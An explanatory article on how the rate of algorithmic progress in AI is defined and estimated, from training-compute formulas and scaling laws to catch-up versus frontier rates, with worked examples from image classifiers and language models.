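# Measuring the rate of algorithmic progress in AI and using it to settle forecasting disputes

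## What algorithmic progress is and how it is expressed as a number

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability. If a laboratory can match a two-year-old model with a tenth of the computation, methods have improved tenfold in two years. The improvement may come from the network's design, the training procedure or the choice of training data. Because this includes data, some authors prefer the term "software progress". Anson Ho uses it in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter article for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

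Researchers usually state the rate as a factor per year, and their estimates range from about 1.6× to about 60×. The best known, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fits a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates roughly 3× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates 16× to 60× for models from 2023 to 2025. Anson Ho's best guess in the newsletter is now about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. These estimates differ partly because the 3× covers only the main training run on text, while the other two also include later stages of training.

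### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models a rough count fits on one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. When the network processes a token, in what is called the forward pass, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so it adds about four more per parameter.

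Take Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of 2022 with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The rule is a good approximation. For OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) it gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compared the rule with an itemised count for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23, against 6.3 × 10^23 on the paper's more careful count. An error of a quarter hardly affects a trend of several-fold a year, but it matters a good deal when a rate is derived from two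 models released a few months apart.

The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models one counts only the active parameters.

### Scaling laws and the shift of the curve

A scaling law is a fitted relation between a model's performance and its training compute, parameters or data. The usual measure of performance is loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 when the developer divides the compute budget well. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%.

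These small exponents are the main reason for quoting improvements in compute. If a new training method lowers the loss by only 5% at the same budget, the old method would need about 2.8 times the compute to match it on the curve of Kaplan and colleagues. This multiple depends on the slope of the curve, which varies between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

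Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a more detailed law to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how far N and D were scaled. The next term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by finite data. The standard advice, from Kaplan and colleagues, had been to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their fit that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and that Gopher was far too large for its compute budget and was trained on far too little text.

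The formula can be used to estimate how much compute that mistake wasted. It gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's parameters and tokens, and the same loss for a model half the size of Chinchilla trained on half as much text (35 billion parameters, 0.7 trillion tokens). By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training the smaller model takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP and training Gopher takes 5.0 × 10^23, so the new recipe reaches the same loss with about 3.4 times less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did a similar calculation for frontier models of their time and found a saving of 2× to 4×, depending on scale. This saving counts as algorithmic progress even though it comes from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens rather than from a new architecture.

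On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, an algorithmic improvement shifts the whole curve to the left. A given capability then requires less compute (the horizontal gap between the old and new curves), and a given amount of compute yields more capability (the vertical gap). Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

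### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for it. Train a model with compute C without the innovation and record its performance. Train another with the same C and the innovation, and record the better performance. Then estimate C′, the compute at which the old method would have reached that better performance. The gain is C′/C. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by the gain. For an innovation worth 2×, used on a run of 10^24 FLOP:

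compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C = (2 × 10^24) / 10^24 = 2

effective compute = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The chips still performed only 10^24 operations. The figure of 2 × 10^24 describes a hypothetical run, twice as large, that used the old method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) makes this kind of comparison explicit. Hernandez and Brown ask how much compute it would have taken to "scale up" the methods of 2012 until they reached the capabilities of 2018, and they allow more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and their study of image classifiers suggested a 25-fold gain in efficiency. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which they report in a section they call more speculative than the rest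 of the paper. They had also considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a very large budget, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer.

The counterfactual becomes harder to test over long intervals. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and the Epoch AI article points out that progress of 10× a year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between them. Checking this directly would require training GPT-2's recipe with a million times DeepSeek-V3's compute, far more than any existing run has used. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to reach a demanding threshold, so there may be no finite multiplier for very old methods.

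Researchers can measure algorithmic progress much better over short ranges of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper on training optimisers, calls the same measure the "compute multiplier". The researchers train the baseline at several compute budgets, join the resulting losses with straight segments, and read off the budget at which the baseline matches the new optimiser. Within the range of budgets tested, this interpolates between actual runs, but beyond that range they extend the nearest segment, so the multiplier is an extrapolation.

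Any figure for effective compute needs a stated baseline, because "10^27 effective FLOP" can't be interpreted without knowing which year's methods count as 1×. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues include a reference year in their equations for this reason. Multiplying compute by a single number also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in its model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replace the single number with a function of compute, because some of the gains they measured grew with scale.

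### Annual factors, orders of magnitude and halving times

The same rate appears in the literature in three units. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then

orders of magnitude a year = log10(g)

halving time in months = 12 × log(2) / log(g)

| Annual factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Halving time | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.20 | 17.7 months | 14.7 years |
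| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| 20× | 1.30 | 2.8 months | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 1.78 | 2.0 months | 1.7 years |

Some authors use the doubling time of effective compute, which equals the halving time when the training budget is held fixed.

The same estimate can look different in different units. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for computer vision from a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cite the same study for a halving time of nine months. Both amount to about 2.5× a year. Rounding can also hide a real difference. The central estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues for language models is a halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, but most people quote it as 3×. The difference is small over one year, but over ten years 2.7× compounds to about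 20,000× and 3× to about 59,000×.

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth rate of 4.1× a year for the training compute of notable models, which is 0.61 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, effective compute grows by 1.09 orders of magnitude a year, or a little over 12×.

### Distillation, post-training and capability indices

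Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case that the Epoch AI article describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. However, the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to match capabilities that a larger model already has, but does not necessarily make higher capabilities possible. It therefore fits the definition of effective compute badly.

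Post-training is any training after the main run on text, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers publish little about how much compute it takes, so most estimates capture post-training poorly. Davidson and colleagues studied a broader class of "post-training enhancements", which also includes prompting and tool use, and found that most of those they surveyed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

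A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) place model ability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale, so that a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on their method. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that no single number really captures what a model can do. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, so converting a two-point gain into a measure of efficiency requires an estimate of how much compute would produce the same gain.

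### Why people argue over the rate

The rate of algorithmic progress most directly affects how soon smaller actors can build what only large developers could build before. Suppose a capability first appears in a very expensive training run, and a smaller actor can afford a thousandth of that compute. If the improved methods are open to everyone and hardware stays the same, the smaller actor must wait more than six years at 3× a year, but less than two at 60× (see the last column of the table). A government preparing for widely available dangerous capabilities therefore has much less time at the faster rate. Pilz and colleagues argue that the same improvements also raise what the biggest spenders can reach, so leaders can stay ahead even as their earlier capabilities spread.

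The rate also affects when new capabilities arrive, though less steeply, because hardware spending contributes too. If a capability needs a thousand times today's effective compute and training budgets keep growing at 4.1× a year, it would arrive in about 3.7 years with algorithmic progress of 1.6× a year, and in about 1.9 years with progress of 10× a year. The Epoch AI article gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of transformative AI, which originally had a median of around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander later argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated algorithmic progress.

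This kind of calculation assumes that savings at performance levels already reached carry over to levels nobody has reached, which may not be true. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% gets cheaper every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%.

The rate of algorithmic progress also matters to the debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Several estimates of that feedback assumed a rate of 3× a year. Using 10× instead makes runaway improvement look more likely, at least before accounting for how much of the measured progress depended on ever larger training runs.

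## Choosing which rate to measure: catching up with old capabilities or advancing the frontier

Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ in the question they answer, as well as in the stages of training they cover. Aaron Scher, who wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's December 2025 estimate, separates two quantities that people often conflate. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute rises because of better algorithms.

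A catch-up rate can be calculated almost directly from public records. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 and used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 therefore passed GPT-4 within 21 months on about a sixth of the training compute, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, but anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can repeat the calculation for many others.

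Measuring frontier progress requires a counterfactual like the one Hernandez and Brown posed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, 24 points above GPT-4. To know how much of that gain came from better methods, we would need to know what OpenAI's 2023 methods would have scored with GPT-5's compute, and nobody trained that model. Researchers usually work around this by training small models with the old methods, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating. Scher points out that if somebody had actually run the old recipe at the larger scale, the comparison would have become a measurement of catch-up.

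### Why catching up is usually faster

Followers have help that the leader lacked, most importantly the leader's own model. They can train on its answers, through distillation or synthetic data. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that this lets a laboratory come close to a leader's broad capabilities with several times less compute. A few billion tokens of a stronger model's output can be enough, compared with the trillions in a main training run.

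Knowing that a result is possible also helps others reproduce it. Once one laboratory succeeds, others put serious effort into doing the same, which Epoch AI calls the "four minute mile" effect. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months from a rough public description of the design. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the compute but scored 80.3% on a standard test, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, so the case is better evidence that ideas spread quickly than that the follower was more efficient. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a clearer example. Several laboratories had their own within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

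Copying still takes time and compute. A follower that learned every secret behind a model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final runs. A catch-up rate calculated from final runs leaves out those experiments.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares progress at the frontier with progress below it. It uses a regression to split the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of training compute, release period, developer and a remainder that these don't explain. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model that could reach a fixed low score (15%, after a correction for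 guessing) fell 50-fold, while that of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. The regression attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

This is good evidence that the compute needed to reach old capabilities falls quickly. It is weaker evidence that frontier progress is slow, because it measures the share of progress that came from better methods, not how fast methods improved. The main regression assigns large and small models the same improvement in methods, 7.5× between the first and last periods. That looks minor next to 5,000×, but if training budgets had stayed constant, the same 7.5× would have explained most of whatever progress was left.

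### Diminishing returns could reverse the order

Scher also suggests that algorithms might matter more at the frontier because extra compute may help less and less as models improve. Suppose a new method adds two points to a model's score. Where a tenfold increase in compute adds five points, the method is equivalent to using about 2.5× as much compute (10^(2/5)). At the frontier, where a tenfold increase might add only one point, the same two points are equivalent to 100× as much. Better algorithms would then be almost the only affordable way to improve. Scher is unsure whether returns diminish this steeply on practical tasks; they do for loss, but benchmark scores don't necessarily track loss.

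The regressions of Mertens and colleagues hint that algorithmic progress differs between smaller and larger models. They split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the benchmark score by 1.10 among the smaller models but only 0.47 among the larger ones. When these slopes are used in the paper's formula for converting a period's improvement into compute, the shared gain between the same two periods is about 1.7× for the smaller models and about 50× for the larger. This is in tension with the paper's claim that better methods matter most below the frontier. But each half contains only 61 models, the gain for the smaller ones is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the compute figures for the largest are guesses, so the result is little more than a reason to keep the question open.

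### Whether distilled models belong in the data

Suppose a laboratory uses 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model, and a rival then trains a student model to nearly the same level with 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the student's training run suggests a tenfold saving in compute. If the count includes the teacher, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so there is no saving.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the main analysis in their *Rosetta Stone* paper because learning from a teacher model distorts the relation between a model's capability and the compute used in its final training run. They acknowledge that this rule is hard to apply. Developers often do not disclose distillation, and even a record-setting model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many recent models probably also trained on unknown amounts of synthetic data, so there is no obvious cutoff for deciding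 which models to exclude.

Scher thinks it is unprincipled to exclude help from existing models when measuring catch-up progress. Existing models will by default help train later ones, he argues, so an estimate of how much compute someone needs to reproduce a capability should account for that help. He acknowledges that developers who are catching up may lose access to the models they learn from, and mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

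Scher seems right to include distilled models when measuring catch-up, because the teacher already exists and the next follower only has to train the student. Ho and colleagues have the better case for excluding them when measuring the frontier, because nobody can distil from a model stronger than any yet built. The choice made little difference to their own result, which was about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them, with wide and overlapping ranges. Distillation may have mattered little for these models, or the sorting may have failed and left many undisclosed distilled models in both datasets.

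### What is missing at the frontier

The most basic gap is training compute. In its index data from May 2026, Epoch AI has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative". Outside estimates can differ widely. Mertens and colleagues, who rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for such models, put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, although Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train.

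The 5,000-fold rise in frontier compute also starts from a low base. Mertens and colleagues measure it from Meta's Llama 2 70B, but GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and scores much higher on Epoch AI's index. Measured from GPT-4, the rise is about 24-fold, assuming GPT-4.5 used about as much compute as Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures and still found that compute dominates, but that version lacks the large proprietary models that make up most of the frontier.

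Laboratories' private methods also differ widely in quality. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same performance. A difference between two laboratories can therefore be mistaken for progress over time. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart with similar capabilities, and GPT-5 used around five times less compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could treat this gap as one month's progress and calculate an annual rate of 5^12, or about 240 million. Statistical models that assume all laboratories have equally good methods have a related problem. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho concedes Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could have substantially biased Ho's earlier estimate, possibly making the growth rate look up to nine times too fast.

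With enough models, such differences might average out, but a new level of capability has only one or two models at first. Ho and colleagues had only three usable model families even for estimating how capability rises with compute when methods stay fixed. All three were versions of Llama, with four models each. Their central estimate of the annual saving in compute ranges from 4× to 20×, depending on which family is used.

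Capability has also risen without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for the main training run than for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so effective that developers could match earlier results with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main run. In the article's illustration, $20 million of main training and $2 million of post-training match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI was short of time, experimental compute and post-training data, so for GPT-5 it applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

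Part of this apparently compute-free progress at the frontier came from scaling up post-training, which had used so little compute that multiplying it added almost nothing to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of the main run's compute to 100% in eight months, at which point doubling it would take as much extra compute as doubling the main run. Figures for the final run also leave out the compute used for experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably larger than that behind GPT-4.5.

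Estimates of frontier progress therefore depend on how they treat reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, and report that adding them back makes the frontier less dependent on scale. Ho and colleagues included reasoning models in their capability scores. On their scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added around 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) at fixed compute. Algorithms could thus account for about a fifth to nine-tenths of the advance.

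### The lag of open models behind closed ones

One substitute that needs no compute estimates is the time that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months, or 8 index points, since January. Its earlier analysis had found a lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

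For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the analysts took the open-weight model with the highest index score so far. They then found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. To allow for noise, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. This generous rule shortens the lag most when scores are noisiest. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, is an example under the stricter rule. It scored 151.6, between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so it was about five months behind.

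The lag is useful for people who worry about who has access to which AI capabilities. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that frontier capabilities were likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. But a lag in months cannot be converted into a rate of algorithmic progress. An open developer might match a closed model after four months. If it used the same compute, methods have not improved at all. If it used a tenth of the compute, the implied rate is 1,000× a year.

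The lag also depends on decisions that have nothing to do with algorithms. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to keep publishing. If a company with a very large budget started to release its weights, the lag would shrink immediately. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to fitting a single continuous trend. In its account, the gap widens whenever a frontier laboratory makes a major advance, as with reasoning models, and closes again as others work out the method. An average over five months could easily cover only one phase of that cycle.

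### Matching the rate to the dispute

The rate of catch-up progress also matters for legal compute thresholds, though less obviously. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe how the EU AI Act imposes requirements on providers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk, a class that includes systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. But the relationship between compute and capability changes as methods improve. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below a 10^25 threshold after about 25 months if catch-up progress is 3× a year, after 12 months at 10×, and after 7 months at 60×.

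That estimate should include distilled models because, as Epoch AI notes, existing compute metrics miss the contribution of distillation. The number of models that cross the threshold is a separate question and depends mainly on training budgets. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will cross it by the end of 2028.

| Dispute | Rate to measure | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
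| How soon dangerous capabilities spread | Catch-up progress, with distilled models included; the open-weight lag as a check | Access to stronger models as teachers; who publishes weights |
| Whether a compute threshold in law still catches the intended models | Catch-up progress near the threshold, with distilled models included | Growth of training budgets |
| When a new capability will arrive | Frontier progress | Growth of training compute; whether past gains continue at higher levels |
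| Whether AI research can accelerate itself | Frontier progress at fixed compute, without a stronger teacher | How far extra research effort raises the rate; how much compute experiments need |

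## Estimating the rate from the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

The most direct way to estimate catch-up progress is to follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, where "cheapest" means the one with the least training compute. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a test and fix a score on it.
2. List the models that reach that score, with their release dates and training compute.
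3. Go through the list in order of date and keep each model that used less compute than every model before it.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against date. Its downward slope is the rate in orders of magnitude a year.
5. Repeat for other scores.
6. Combine the slopes, for instance by taking their mean or median.

This approach needs no scaling law and no guess about how an old recipe would perform at a larger scale. But the estimated rate depends on the few record-setting models kept in step 3, so an error in the data for one of them can change it greatly.

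### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown popularized the method in 2020 with a study of image classifiers. Their fixed score was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses include the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet.

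They measured 16 networks, and six of these set records. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public table that accompanied the study, lists their dates and compute (converted here to FLOP):

| Network | Date | Compute to match AlexNet (10^15 FLOP) | Reduction since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 268 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 61 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 24 | 11× |
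| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 13 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 10 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 6 | 44× |

A line fitted to the logarithms of these six figures falls by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. This is a factor of 1.7 a year, or a halving time of 15.7 months, which agrees with the published 16 months. Using only the first and last points gives 15.4 months, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

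The other ten networks set no record. VGG-11, for example, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although it was more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained. Leaving it out is reasonable, because anyone who wanted AlexNet's accuracy with as little compute as possible would have picked a different network.

Hernandez and Brown's comparison was unusually well controlled. All the networks learned from the same images, and compute was counted only until each network matched AlexNet's accuracy. The result was still sensitive to details. Many networks matched AlexNet on their 31st pass through the training images, because the standard training schedule sharply cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) at that point. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by 2× to 4× without meaningfully changing final accuracy. AlexNet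 had also reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

Other tasks gave very different rates. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate image classifier, halved every 17 months. For English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving time of six months. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the compute after only two months, a rate of more than 15,000× a year if sustained. Hernandez and Brown caution that the Dota figure covers one research group over a short time and isn't comparable to the progress of a whole field. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates a shorter halving time for vision, nine months, but its 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months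 includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

The measurement also leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible, since the line starts only when a model first reaches the score. Hernandez and Brown suspect that new capabilities may represent efficiency gains of 100× or more that the method never records. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* says that a new capability usually takes a lot of compute to obtain and that refined versions then become much more efficient, similar to the two-stage development of computer chips. If so, the first model on the line will often be one that took a lot of compute to train.

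### Language models, 2023 to 2025

Scher applied the same procedure to language models in an estimate for MIRI. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was a plain average of ten benchmarks. For his main analysis he kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely". He then set a threshold at every fifth point from 5 to 65 and fitted a line for each. Each threshold defines what he calls a bucket, which contains every model that scores at or above it.

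| Score of at least | Record-setting models | First to last record | Fall in compute per year | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
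| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

Two models had reached 65, but only one of them set a record, so that bucket has no line.

The weights are Scher's judgement of how far to trust each bucket. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57× (which he rounds to 60×), a halving time of 2.0 months. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher averages the slopes in orders of magnitude, which is important because a plain average of the yearly factors would be about 2,500×, nearly all of it from the bucket for 45.

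Scher's own estimate takes other evidence into account as well as these two figures. He puts catch-up progress over the last couple of years and the following year at about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho and colleagues tried a similar procedure with their own capability scores, and their estimates ranged from 2× to 400× across buckets, with a median of about 10×.

The most extreme slopes in the table come from short periods. The line for a score of 45 falls about 330-fold in less than seven months, which would be 30,000× if it continued at the same rate for a full year. The 2.1× for a score of 50 comes from two models that appeared 36 days apart and differ in compute by about 8%. Scher gave the bucket for 50 no weight, but he gave the bucket for 45 a weight of 8, just below his maximum of 9. Without the bucket for 45, the weighted mean would be about 25× instead of 57×.

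The twelve slopes are also not independent measurements. Five of the lines end on the same day in September 2025 and three others on the same day in July, probably because one very efficient model set the last record in several buckets. An error in that model's compute figure would shift all of those slopes in the same direction, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

### A check with two Qwen models

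Scher tested the result on two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its compute is

1.1 × 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. According to *Primers • Qwen3*, a technical guide, it has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. Scher puts its compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the same formula gives for 3.3 billion active parameters. The newer model therefore used 11 times less compute. At 57× a year, a fall of that size should take

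12 × log(11.0) / log(57.1) ≈ 7.1 months

Scher counts about 7.5 months between the two releases. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026) gives the dates as 19 September 2024 and 29 April 2025, which is a slightly shorter gap. By then Qwen3-30B-A3B had surpassed Qwen2.5-72B. The same fall would have taken more than ten months at 16× a year, and more than two years at 3× a year.

This comparison benefits from token counts supplied by the developer, and because one company made both models, differences between laboratories don't affect it. But Scher picked the pair partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. Models chosen this way tend to lie close to a line drawn through that frontier, so the check mostly shows that the arithmetic works on a familiar example. It cannot show whether other developers improved as quickly.

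The newer model is also a reasoning model, and it produced about seven times as many tokens as the older one on the index's tests. The extra reasoning does not explain the whole result, because Scher found that the two base models (the versions before post-training) were also very close in capability, though on different benchmarks. An elevenfold reduction in training compute therefore seems to hold without the extra reasoning.

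### How the method goes wrong

Because step 3 keeps only the lowest compute figures, it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Suppose ten models used the same compute, and estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will then be about a third of the true figure on average. If the ten models came out over a year, the records would show a nearly threefold fall even without any progress. Overestimates don't cancel this out, because they affect the line only when they belong to the first model that reaches a score.

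An early version of Scher's analysis had this problem. It gave rates of around 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had compute figures he now considers wrong for a few models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He checked the models that most influenced the lines and corrected some entries by hand. Even small, carefully kept tables can contain such errors. For the two networks at ResNet-50's accuracy, OpenAI lists compute figures that differ by a factor of 23 but gives the reduction as 10×.

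A first model that used more compute than it needed has a similar effect at the start of the line. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score bucket about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. As in the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5, a gap between two laboratories appears in the fitted line as progress over time.

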